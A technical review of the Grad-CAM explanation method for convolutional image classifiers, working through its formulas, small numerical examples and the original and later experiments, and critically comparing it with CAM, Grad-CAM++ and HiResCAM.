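In the third step, Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over each feature map:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i, j).

This leaves 512 weights. If every cell of feature map k rose by a small amount δ, the target score would change by about Z · α_k · δ. So if α_k is positive, more of the pattern, spread evenly over the picture, would raise the boxer score.

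The fourth step adds up the feature maps with these weights, as CAM does, and the fifth sets negative totals to zero:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j) ).

Finally, the software rescales L to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the photograph using bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new points with weighted averages of the nearest cells. The enlargement adds no information. Rescaling removes information about the original values, so the strongest cell of every map comes out equally red, whether its value was 10 or 0.1.

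Selvaraju and colleagues call α_k a partial linearisation of the layers above the feature maps. For a given photograph, each ReLU in those layers either passes its input on or blocks it. As long as none of them switches, the layers act as a linear function whose coefficients are the derivatives. These coefficients vary between photographs, so a feature map for striped fur can have a positive weight in one and a negative weight in another. CAM uses the same weights for every photograph once training ends.

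Selvaraju and colleagues tested several of these choices by measuring how often each failed to locate an object with one guess. Their standard version had an error of 59.65 percent. Taking the largest derivative in each feature map instead of the mean gave almost the same error, 59.96 percent. Averaging the absolute values of the derivatives did slightly better, at 58.19 percent, although the maps looked somewhat worse. They point out that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so this test hardly penalises a map that confuses classes.

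Leaving out the ReLU raised the error to 74.98 percent. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that negative cells probably belong to other categories, and that a map that includes them sometimes covers more than the chosen object. The size of the increase is odd, because they drew their boxes around the cells above 15 percent of the maximum, and a negative cell falls below that limit with or without the ReLU. The increase may come from rescaling. If the cells of a map are 3, 0, 0 and −1, and software rescales them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, the two zero cells become 0.25, which is above the limit, and end up inside the box.

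### Why Grad-CAM contains the earlier method

On a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM apart from a constant factor and the ReLU. The proof is short. In such a network

y = Σ_k w_k F_k, where F_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i, j).

Raising one cell of feature map k by a small amount t raises the mean F_k by t/Z, and so raises the score by w_k · t/Z. The derivative is therefore the same in every cell:

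∂y/∂A_k(i, j) = w_k / Z.

The mean of Z equal numbers is that number, so

α_k = w_k / Z.

Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is thus Σ_k (w_k/Z) A_k(i, j), or M(i, j)/Z. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) derives the same derivative by working backward from the score. The derivative of the score with respect to the pooled value F_k is w_k, and backpropagation through the average divides it equally among the Z cells, giving w_k/Z for each.

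In the small example Z is 4, so the weights 3 and −1 become 0.75 and −0.25.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Class activation map | 12 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Grad-CAM before the ReLU | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four Grad-CAM values add up to the score of 2.5 before the ReLU and to 3 after it, so even in this simplest case, a finished Grad-CAM map lacks the completeness of integrated gradients.

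The main text of the 2016 paper states that α_k equals w_k, but its appendix includes the factor 1/Z. The two would be equal if the network summed the cells, as in Zhou and colleagues' notation, instead of averaging them. Rescaling removes the factor, so it doesn't affect the picture, but it does matter when comparing unscaled values from layers with different numbers of cells.

In the 2019 journal version, Selvaraju and colleagues list the same localisation errors for CAM and Grad-CAM on the original GoogLeNet, 60.09 percent with one guess and 49.34 percent with five. Zhou and colleagues had published the same figures for CAM in 2015, but with a limit of 20 percent for their boxes, where the later paper used 15. The later paper may have reused the 2015 figures, so they are weak evidence of a separate measurement, though the proof does not depend on them.

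Grad-CAM and CAM are no longer equivalent on more complicated networks. The fully connected layers in VGG-16 treat each position separately, so a dog-face response at the top left can have a different derivative from the same response at the bottom right. Grad-CAM replaces both derivatives with the average over all positions, while *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM* proposes keeping the derivative of each cell. Grad-CAM is therefore an approximation on VGG-16 and needs testing, unlike CAM, which divides up the score exactly on the networks that allow it.

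### Which layer to use

Selvaraju and colleagues say that localisation is poorer at earlier layers because the cells there draw on smaller areas of the image and respond to less meaningful patterns. The formula may also contribute, because it applies a single weight to all the cells of a feature map, of which there are 784 in the 28 by 28 layers of VGG-16. A map that responds to edges has high values on the dog, the cat and the rug, so a positive weight highlights all three.

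In the extreme case, if the layer were the photograph itself, Grad-CAM would compute one weight each for red, green and blue and add the weighted channels together. The result would be a tinted or greyish copy of the photograph that highlighted the dog no more than a cat of the same colour. Grad-CAM can separate the two animals only if some feature maps respond mainly to one of them.

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM maps from different layers of a 200-layer ResNet. Maps from neighbouring layers differed little, though they differed more where the network reduces the size of its feature maps. Only maps from the last group of blocks located the cat and the dog correctly. The 18-layer and 50-layer versions behaved similarly.

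### Guided Grad-CAM

A 14 by 14 map can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" is on the cat, but not whether it is in the stripes or the ears. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation by enlarging the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplying the two maps pixel by pixel. The product, guided Grad-CAM, shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog. Replacing guided backpropagation with deconvolution gave similar results, but with more artefacts.

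Suppose a pixel on one of the cat's stripes has a value of 0.5 in the guided backpropagation image, 0.8 in the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" and 0.1 in the map for "boxer". Multiplying the guided value by each map's value gives 0.40 for "tiger cat" and 0.05 for "boxer", so the stripe stands out in the first combined image and almost disappears in the second. This difference comes entirely from Grad-CAM, while guided backpropagation determines which details appear within the cat.

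Selvaraju and colleagues describe the stripes as important for predicting this kind of cat. They may well be right, but guided Grad-CAM would probably show the stripes anyway, because guided backpropagation tends to reproduce patterned parts of the photograph. The sharp detail is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relied on them. A better test would be to cover or blur the stripes and measure the score.

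Selvaraju and colleagues also tried combining the methods differently, by using the guided rule at each ReLU while computing the weights α_k. The localisation error fell slightly, from 59.65 to 59.14 percent, but the maps separated the classes less well. With the deconvolution rule, the error rose to 83.95 percent. They conclude that negative derivatives, which both rules discard, carry information about the class.

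### Changing the target score

Every step of Grad-CAM before the final ReLU is linear in the target score, which makes it possible to predict how changing the target will change the map. If the target is the sum of two scores, their weights add, and so do their maps before the ReLU. Multiplying the target by a positive constant multiplies the whole map by the same constant, which makes no difference once the map is rescaled.

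Gradient-based methods can differentiate either the raw class score or the probability p, and Lerma and Lucas suggest ln p as a third option. For a single Grad-CAM map, ln p should give the same picture as p, apart from rounding errors. The derivative of ln p is the derivative of p divided by p, so all weights change by the same factor. Methods such as integrated gradients, which average derivatives over many images with different values of p, can give a different result.

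Grad-CAM gives different maps for the raw score and the probability, and the evidence on which is better is mixed. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) tests Lerma and Lucas's objection to raw scores by adding the same quantity, computed from one corner of the last feature maps, to every class score. The raw-score map then no longer locates a football, while the probability map stays the same. The alteration is artificial, so the test does not show how often trained classifiers have this fault.

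Lerma and Lucas still prefer raw scores for Grad-CAM, but *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that CAM-type methods tended to do better with probabilities. The tests used networks with a planted trigger, a pattern that controls the output and that a good map should mark. Such a trigger is an unusually strong cue, so the result may not apply to ordinary photographs.

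### Evidence against a class

Selvaraju and colleagues also use the negative of the score as a target, to find regions that count against a class. All weights change sign:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij −∂y/∂A_k(i, j).

The rest of the procedure stays the same. The map before the ReLU is linear in the gradients, so it also changes sign. The new map therefore shows the values that the ReLU removed from the ordinary one, with their signs flipped. In the small example, it has 0.5 at the bottom right, on the striped fur, and 0 elsewhere.

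They call these maps counterfactual explanations and state that removing what they highlight would make the network more confident in its decision. This is correct in the small example, where setting the striped-fur response to zero raises the boxer score from 2.5 to 3, by exactly the 0.5 in the map. It may not hold in VGG-16, because removing a whole animal is a large change and the gradient describes only small ones. Removing the region and running the network again would show whether it holds for a given picture.

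Such a map also depends on whether the target is a raw score or a probability. If the target is the raw boxer score, the cat appears only if its feature maps lower that score. If it is the boxer probability, the maps of competing classes count negatively, as Cai showed, so the cat can appear simply because it supports "tiger cat".

The weights are also useful without a heat map. In the 2019 version of the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes and used an existing method to name its feature maps after the concepts they respond to. They then listed the five concepts with the highest weights and the five with the lowest. For a picture classified as a bookshop, the first list included "book" and "shelf", and the second included "sky", "road", "water" and "car". They interpreted a negative weight as a sign that the absence of the concept raises the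 score. None of the concepts in the second list normally occurs in a bookshop, and a feature map full of zeros adds nothing to a heat map, whatever its weight. The lists can therefore include things that would change the score if they appeared, while a heat map shows only responses to what is in the photograph.

### Captions and answers

Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a captioning model in which VGG-16 processes the picture and a second network generates the caption word by word. They used the log probability of the whole caption as the target. For a caption about people flying kites, the map highlighted every kite and every person, although many were small. For another picture, it highlighted a pizza and a man but not a nearby woman, whom the caption did not mention.

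The log probability of a caption is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so the caption's map before the ReLU is the sum of the maps for its words. If "kite" depends strongly on the picture and "people" only weakly, the caption's map will mainly highlight the kites. Evidence for one word can also cancel evidence against another in the same cell of the map.

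In the 2019 version, Selvaraju and colleagues computed separate maps for words such as "bike", "bench" and "bus". They took the words from human-written captions and used the score for each word at its position in the caption. Each map shows which image regions make the word more likely at that position, even if the program would have produced a different word.

Selvaraju and colleagues treated questions about pictures in a similar way. A network received a photograph of a fire hydrant and the question of what colour it was, and chose among 1,000 possible answers. Grad-CAM can use the score for any answer to make a map, whether or not the network chose that answer. The map for "red" marked the lower part of the hydrant, the map for "yellow" its cap, and the map for "yellow and red" the whole hydrant. They present the ability to explain such networks as an advantage over CAM. Zhou and colleagues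 had already applied CAM to one simple question-answering network, but CAM cannot handle networks that process the picture and the question together through several layers.

Rescaling can mislead in all of these cases. A word's probability may hardly depend on the picture if the word follows almost automatically from the words before it, as "hydrant" follows "fire". Its derivatives are then tiny, but after rescaling its strongest cell is as red as the strongest cell for "kite". Readers can see the difference in size only if the maps include their original scales.

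## The first evidence for Grad-CAM, 2016 to 2017

Selvaraju and colleagues concluded from their experiments with VGG-16 and other networks that Grad-CAM's maps were easier for people to interpret and more faithful to the network than those of all existing methods. Their evidence is stronger for localisation and class discrimination than for faithfulness.

### Boxes around objects

The main localisation test used the validation images from the 2015 ImageNet contest. Selvaraju and colleagues made a map for each class that VGG-16 predicted, then drew a box around the area above a threshold, again 15 percent of the map's maximum. A prediction counted as correct only if the class and the box were both right. They compared Grad-CAM with the plain gradient, with CAM on the rebuilt VGG-16, and with c-MWP (contrastive marginal winning probability), a 2016 method that passes probabilities back through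 the layers from the chosen class.

| Method | Localisation error, one guess | Localisation error, five guesses | Correct boxes among correctly classified pictures, one guess | The same, five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| CAM | 57.20% | 45.14% | 64.3% | 62.5% |
| Plain gradient | 61.12% | 51.46% | 55.8% | 54.5% |
| c-MWP | 70.92% | 63.04% | 41.8% | 41.5% |

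Grad-CAM did slightly better than CAM with one guess and slightly worse with five. The text of the 2017 paper mentions only the comparison with one guess. (The error of 59.65 percent in the tests of the ReLU and other design choices is higher because those tests used a single crop of each picture instead of ten.)

These localisation errors include every misclassified picture, however good its box. With one guess, the original VGG-16 misclassified 30.38 percent of the pictures and the rebuilt one 33.40 percent. The table therefore also gives the share of correct boxes among the pictures that each network classified correctly, calculated from the published error rates. By that measure, CAM drew better boxes than Grad-CAM with both one guess and five, although the comparison is approximate because the two networks classified different pictures correctly. Grad-CAM's small lead in the overall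 error thus comes from using the more accurate original network. That is a practical advantage for anyone who wants to keep that network, but it is not evidence that weights from gradients locate objects better than learned weights.

A box test also penalises maps that cover only part of an object. When Selvaraju and colleagues used their maps as starting points for outlining objects, the maps marked some people's faces but not their clothes, perhaps because faces best distinguish people from other categories. Such a map may be faithful to the classifier, but the box drawn from it will be much too small.

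They ran a similar test on the captioning network. A separate program proposed five regions per picture, each with its own caption, and they computed a Grad-CAM map for each caption. Then they divided the average value inside the region by the average outside it. A uniform map would score 1.0. Grad-CAM scored 3.27, guided backpropagation 2.32 and guided Grad-CAM 6.38. Guided backpropagation barely responds to the choice of class in a classifier, so its 2.32 may largely reflect the presence of prominent objects in captioned regions. That makes it a fairer baseline than 1.0. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the other two maps together, which makes its high score less surprising. If two maps are each concentrated inside a region but otherwise unrelated, the ratio for their product is roughly the product of their ratios, which here would be about 7.6.

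### The pointing game

In the pointing game, an existing test, the experimenter names an object in the picture, and the method scores a hit if the strongest point of its map lies on that object. The test uses only objects that are in the picture, so a method's score does not drop if its map for "bird" highlights a zebra in a picture without birds.

The 2019 journal version of the Grad-CAM paper describes a stricter version of the pointing game. It uses maps for the network's five highest-rated classes, some of which are usually not in the picture. If a map's maximum falls below a threshold, the method rejects that class, and a correct rejection counts as a success. Grad-CAM succeeded in 70.58 percent of cases and c-MWP in 60.30 percent. The appendix lists these figures for VGG-16, but a footnote mentions a GoogLeNet.

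This game tests localisation and part of class discrimination, since a map for an absent class should be weak. But the rejections that earned Grad-CAM some of its points depend on the map's maximum before rescaling, which a reader cannot see in the coloured picture. A threshold on the network's class probability would probably reject many of the absent classes too, so part of Grad-CAM's lead may come from how closely the maximum of its maps follows the class score.

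### Asking people which class they see

To test class discrimination, Selvaraju and colleagues recruited 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They chose photographs with exactly two marked categories from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, and used VGG-16 and AlexNet to make maps for one category at a time. For each map, workers said which of the two categories it depicted. The researchers collected nine answers for each of 90 image-category pairs, or 810 answers per method.

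| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| Deconvolution | 53.33% |
| Deconvolution multiplied by Grad-CAM | 60.37% |

(The 2017 text gives 61.23 percent for the combination with deconvolution as well. This looks like a slip, because the table in the 2016 paper has 60.37.)

Selvaraju and colleagues confirm in a short workshop version of the paper that the workers chose between the two categories in the photograph, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Guided Grad-CAM scored about 11 percentage points above chance, and guided backpropagation scored below chance. The 16.79-point improvement they report is therefore partly due to guided backpropagation's poor score.

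The score below chance may be due to how many maps were made per photograph. If a map looks the same for both categories, workers will tend to name the more prominent object. This habit would give exactly 50 percent if every photograph appeared once for each category. The workshop version describes maps for one of the two categories, while the 2017 version describes maps for both. With only one map per photograph, the score could fall below 50 percent when the chosen category was the less prominent one.

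Random variation is another possibility. If all 810 answers were independent, a result within about 3.5 points of 50 percent would be consistent with chance. But nine people looking at the same picture are likely to agree, and if they always agreed, the margin would be about 10.5 points. Guided Grad-CAM's result is just outside this wider margin, and guided backpropagation's is well within it.

The experiment is good evidence that multiplying by Grad-CAM makes the pictures differ between classes in a way that people recognise, though the workers still chose wrongly almost four times in ten. It is not evidence that the pictures are faithful to the classifier, because a program that cut out the named object without using the classifier would have done better. The workers also never judged a plain Grad-CAM map, only its product with a sharper image.

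### Which network looks more reliable

Another 54 workers saw maps from VGG-16 and AlexNet for the same photograph and rated the networks' relative reliability, from +2 if VGG-16 seemed clearly more reliable to −2 if AlexNet did. VGG-16 was the better classifier, with a mean average precision (a summary of accuracy across the categories) of 79.09 percent against AlexNet's 69.20 percent. Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers could not judge the networks by whether their predictions were right.

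VGG-16 received an average reliability score of 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with guided Grad-CAM. According to the workshop version, guided Grad-CAM led people to score VGG-16 as clearly more reliable, but 1.27 is closer to "slightly more reliable" (1) than to "clearly more reliable" (2).

Guided backpropagation alone produced most of the effect, though it reveals little about why a network chose a class. The workers may have preferred the better-looking picture. Nie and colleagues later found that small filters help guided backpropagation reproduce the photograph, and VGG-16 has much smaller filters in its first layer than AlexNet. VGG-16, the more accurate of the two, might therefore have produced the more attractive pictures for a reason unrelated to its accuracy. Ruling that out would require several pairs of networks with the same layout but different accuracy. The experiment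 tests only whether the pictures lead people to choose the more accurate network, not any of the three claims about heat maps. Later user studies returned to the question of what people can do with such maps.

### Agreement with occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as the reference for measuring faithfulness. They divided each photograph into an 8 by 8 grid, covered one square at a time and recorded how far the class score fell, counting any rise as zero. They also added up the heat map's values in each square. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if both put the 64 squares in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, and averaged it over 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007.

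| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

Grad-CAM did best among the methods that do not combine two maps. But its rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254, so the order of the squares in a Grad-CAM map accounts for only about 6 percent (0.254 squared) of the variation in their order under occlusion. Adding the fine detail from guided backpropagation barely raises the correlation, which fits the suspicion that this detail comes more from the photograph than from the classifier.

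The low figures may come from the occlusion test rather than the heat maps. Each square is only 28 pixels wide, so occlusion may miss parts that can stand in for one another, such as a dog's two ears. All squares that raised the score when covered tie at zero, even though their values in the heat map may differ. The size of the patch also matters. For a picture of the occlusion method, Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 because the result looked sharp and smooth. The experiment supports the claim that Grad-CAM is more faithful than competing methods by this measure, but its agreement with occlusion is too weak to trust a single map without checking it.

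Grad-CAM did much better on a network that answers questions about pictures, with a correlation of 0.60 against 0.42 for guided backpropagation. The network, pictures and target score all differ from those in the classification test, so the higher figure can't be assumed to hold for classifiers. For a similar network, the Grad-CAM paper also compared the maps with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. The correlation was 0.136 over 1,374 pairs of question and picture, where random maps would score 0. The paper took this as a sign that the network had learned to locate the relevant regions without being taught to. The correlation is small, and it measures agreement with people, so a faithful map would score poorly if the network reasoned differently from them.

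### Doctors and nurses

In their best-known application, Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. The network did well on its validation pictures but reached only 82 percent accuracy on a wider test. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was misclassifying several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. This bias came from the training pictures, in which 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women.

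They added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. The retrained network reached 90 percent accuracy on a more balanced test set. In their examples, the new maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

The case is a persuasive example of how a heat map can help. The maps suggested a cause, a count of the training pictures confirmed it, and retraining with better data reduced the errors. The count and the retraining are both stronger evidence than the maps. A red patch on a face shows only a location, and the network could have been using age, glasses or a surgical cap as easily as sex. Listing the misclassified pictures by sex would probably have revealed the same problem without a heat map, but nobody tested this with a team that had only the list. The rise from 82 to 90 percent measures the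 effect of balancing the data, so it doesn't show how well Grad-CAM works.

### Evidence for a class that lost

Selvaraju and colleagues also examined pictures that VGG-16 had misclassified. For one, the network predicted "sandbar" when the correct label was "volcano". The map for "sandbar" highlighted the foreground, and the map for "volcano" highlighted the volcano. They concluded that apparently unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations. The maps make the error easier to understand, but it is easy to find a plausible explanation once the error is known. The researchers did not cover the foreground to see whether the prediction changed to "volcano".

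The adversarial experiment in the 2019 journal version is an extreme case of this situation. An adversarial image is one that has been altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify it. The experiment used the photograph of the boxer and the tiger cat, altered so that VGG-16 gave almost all of its probability to a class that was not in the picture and close to zero to both animals. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still marked the cat and the dog, respectively. The journal version calls this robustness to adversarial perturbations. The 2017 conference version does not include the experiment.

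The map can fairly be called robust as a way to locate objects, since it succeeds where the classification fails. It is less reassuring as an explanation of the network's decision, because it looks as it would if the network had recognised a cat, even though the network had assigned almost no probability to a cat.

This can happen, for example, in a small network that ends in global average pooling. Suppose that a feature map for striped fur has a weight of 3 for "tiger cat" and a value of 2 at the bottom right, with zeros elsewhere. The alteration doesn't change this map, but it produces values of 4 in both top cells of another map, whose weight for "tiger cat" is −5.

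| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Cat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before the ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Altered, before the ReLU | −5 | −5 | 0 | 1.5 | −8.5 |
| Finished map, original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Finished map, altered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −8.5 |

The score falls by 10, which makes "tiger cat" about 22,000 times less probable relative to any class whose score stayed the same. The finished map does not change, because the ReLU removes the negative cells that caused the fall. In VGG-16 the alteration may affect the feature maps and their weights in more complicated ways, but the same steps of the method can hide its effect.

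On this reading, the map for "tiger cat" shows that the last convolutional layer still contains responses that favour a cat. This is useful to know about the network, and it suggests that the alteration worked largely by adding evidence for something else. It does not explain why the other class scored higher. The result counts less against Grad-CAM than Nie and colleagues' result does against guided backpropagation, whose image still showed a panda after they switched the target to "busby", because the Grad-CAM target was "tiger cat" both times.

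Using the probability as the target would subtract the winning class's map, but the difference could still be positive on the cat. Someone who wants to know why the network was wrong should start with the winning class's map, restore the original pixels in the region it highlights, and check whether the answer changes back.

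## Changing how the feature maps are weighted, 2017 to 2026

Most of Grad-CAM's successors keep its weighted sum of feature maps but change the weights to address different faults. Grad-CAM could miss some of the objects in a picture, highlight cells that lower the class score, or give a map too coarse to show details. A map that covers more of an object does better on localisation but is not necessarily more faithful to the classifier, so it matters what each test measured.

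### Several objects of one class

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) show photographs of several dogs in which Grad-CAM fails to highlight every dog properly. To explain why, they imagine a picture with three objects, each activating a different feature map of 80 cells. The objects cover 15, 4 and 2 cells, and the derivative is assumed to be 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average derivative over all 80 cells, so the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest object appears less than a seventh as bright as the largest.

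The example works only if the derivative is zero wherever the pattern is absent. In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, every cell of a feature map has the same derivative, so Grad-CAM's weight doesn't depend on the size of the object. This fault can therefore occur in VGG-16 but not at the last layer of a ResNet.

Grad-CAM++ replaces the mean with a weighted sum that includes only positive derivatives:

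α_k = Σ_ij β_k(i, j) · ReLU(∂y/∂A_k(i, j)).

To find the coefficients β, Chattopadhyay and colleagues required the weighted totals of the feature maps to add up to the score, then differentiated this equation twice. The result contains second and third derivatives, but these become easy to compute if the target is the exponential of the raw score. With g for the derivative of the raw score at cell (i, j), the formula simplifies to

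β_k(i, j) = 1 / (2 + g · Σ_ab A_k(a, b)),

and the method needs only one backward pass, like Grad-CAM.

To test faithfulness, they multiplied each photograph by its heat map, which darkens the areas where the map has low values, and ran the classifier on the result. The average drop is the mean percentage by which the probability of the predicted class fell, counting any rise as zero. They also recorded how often the probability rose.

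| Network and pictures | Average drop, Grad-CAM | Average drop, Grad-CAM++ | Probability rose, Grad-CAM | Probability rose, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 82.86% | 62.75% | 3.16% | 8.24% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 46.56% | 36.84% | 13.42% | 17.05% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 30.36% | 28.90% | 22.11% | 22.16% |
| VGG-16, PASCAL VOC 2007 | 28.54% | 19.53% | 21.43% | 18.96% |
| ResNet-50, PASCAL VOC 2007 | 20.86% | 16.19% | 21.99% | 19.52% |

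With ResNet-50, the advantage almost disappears on ImageNet, which fits the argument about pooling, but a gap of nearly 5 points remains on PASCAL VOC. On that dataset, Grad-CAM raised the probability more often with both networks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not discuss this result when they describe the VGG-16 figures as further support for their method.

The average drop also rewards large maps, since a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged and scores zero, the best possible result. Cai cites a deliberately useless method called Fake-CAM, which gives nearly every pixel the same value and scores almost perfectly on both measures. Chattopadhyay and colleagues anticipated this objection with a test that gives better evidence of faithfulness than the average drop. They kept equal shares of the pixels from both methods' maps and found that Grad-CAM++ preserved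 at least as much of the classifier's confidence as Grad-CAM at every share.

In the Grad-CAM++ paper's localisation test, the score was the area shared by the heat map and the marked box, divided by the total area they covered together. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.34 and Grad-CAM 0.33 when all non-zero pixels were counted, and 0.38 and 0.28 with a threshold at a quarter of the maximum. Using the same threshold for both methods favours the one whose maps have more pixels of medium brightness. If each method had used the better of these two settings, the gap would have been 0.05 instead of 0.10.

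Chattopadhyay and colleagues also asked 13 people with no knowledge of the field to compare the two methods' maps for 250 pictures. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08, and "same" 84.23. Participants chose the map that best described the object, so their answers were closer to a judgement of localisation, although the paper describes them as a measure of trust.

### Whether the coefficients matter

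The coefficients β have very little effect. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, computed them for VGG-16. For a sample image, most lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and the values for 10,000 further images also clustered around 1/2. They are close to 1/2 because g times the total of the feature map is usually small compared with the 2 in the denominator. A constant factor of 1/2 disappears when the software rescales the map, leaving Grad-CAM with the negative derivatives set to zero.

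They also found errors in the derivation. The original requirement gives one equation per class for thousands of unknown coefficients, so it has infinitely many solutions. The derivation then treats the coefficients as constants, although they depend on the feature maps. This is like solving βx = x² by differentiating both sides with β held fixed, which gives β = 2x instead of β = x. The formula is also numerically unstable. β becomes very large in magnitude when the denominator is close to zero, and it ranged from about −1.4 million to 560,000 across the 10,000 images.

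Lerma and Lucas compared the methods on 4,219 images that VGG-16 classified correctly with a probability above 0.5. They multiplied each image by each method's heat map, as in the average drop test, and divided the resulting probabilities.

| Comparison (geometric mean of the ratios) | Raw score as target | Probability as target |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Positive derivatives only against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
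| Grad-CAM++ against positive derivatives only | 1.06 | 1.01 |

On a logarithmic scale, dropping the negative derivatives accounts for about 70 percent of the gain with raw scores and over 90 percent with probabilities, so calling the two methods equivalent is a slight exaggeration for raw scores. An experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues also suggests that the gain depends on dropping these derivatives. When they kept the coefficients but let negative derivatives back in, the average drop on PASCAL VOC rose to 32.43 percent, which is worse than plain Grad-CAM.

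Dropping negative derivatives makes heat maps worse at distinguishing between classes. Suppose a network with global average pooling is given an image of a boxer dog and a striped cat. Its feature map for fur has a value of 2 on both animals and a weight of 1 for "boxer". Its feature map for stripes has a value of 2 on the cat only and a weight of −1. Grad-CAM gives 2 on the dog and 2 − 2 = 0 on the cat. Without the negative weight, both animals get 2, so the map for "boxer" covers the cat as well.

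Cai observes this kind of behaviour in practice, naming Grad-CAM++ among the methods that tend to mark the foreground even when the target is the absent orchid. Cai also compared average drops on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the feature maps just before the final pooling. Grad-CAM had a lower average drop than Grad-CAM++ on all seven convolutional networks that end in global average pooling, such as ResNet-50, where the figures were 13.84 and 14.27 percent. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ had the lower average drop, by 0.23 points. The case for Grad-CAM++ therefore rests mainly on localisation, on networks where the derivatives vary between cells.

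### Averaging over the cells

Rachel Draelos and Lawrence Carin object to averaging the gradients at all. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* shows that averaging can highlight places that the network did not use or that lowered the score. A minimal example is a feature map of two cells, with values 2 and 4, that feeds a linear layer with weights 3 and −1.

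| | First cell | Second cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Derivative of the score | 3 | −1 | |
| Contribution to the score | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| HiResCAM before the ReLU | 6 | −4 | 2 |

Grad-CAM averages the derivatives 3 and −1 to get a weight of 1, and its map is therefore a copy of the feature map. The second cell is the brightest, although setting it to zero would raise the score from 2 to 6. Whatever the derivatives are, Grad-CAM can only make a feature map stronger, weaker or negative as a whole. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own derivative:

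L(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k ∂y/∂A_k(i, j) · A_k(i, j) ).

This is provably correct for a network that ends in one fully connected layer. The score of such a network is y = Σ w_k(i, j) · A_k(i, j) + b, where the sum runs over all cells of all feature maps. The derivative of the score with respect to each cell is w_k(i, j), so the products in the map are exactly the terms that the network adds up. Before the ReLU, the map's total is therefore the score minus the constant b.

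If a network has global average pooling before its single linear layer, averaging the derivatives doesn't change them, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer. This applies to ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets (in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers). On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, the two methods give different maps and neither has a guarantee. Draelos and Carin recommend a network with a single fully connected layer to anyone who needs a trustworthy explanation. Even with such a network, the guarantee covers only the cells of the last feature maps, not the pixels of the photograph.

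The HiResCAM experiments used versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without average pooling, so that HiResCAM and Grad-CAM would produce different maps. They measured how far each map was from the true contributions of the cells. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily 0 for every category, because the true contributions are the HiResCAM map. Grad-CAM's distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, so averaging the gradients does alter maps on real photographs.

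Grad-CAM localised objects better than HiResCAM. With the best threshold for each method and category, its overlap with the outlined objects was 31.8 percent on the ResNet, against 29.1 for HiResCAM, and 29.4 against 28.9 on the DenseNet. In 3,750 answers, 42 online workers rated Grad-CAM's highlights as larger, rounder and more focused on the object for most categories. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with an object cannot test faithfulness, since a classifier may recognise a train by its tracks. They give medical examples in which a misleading heat map could matter. For two lung abnormalities in chest scans, Grad-CAM made it seem that the network had relied on the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

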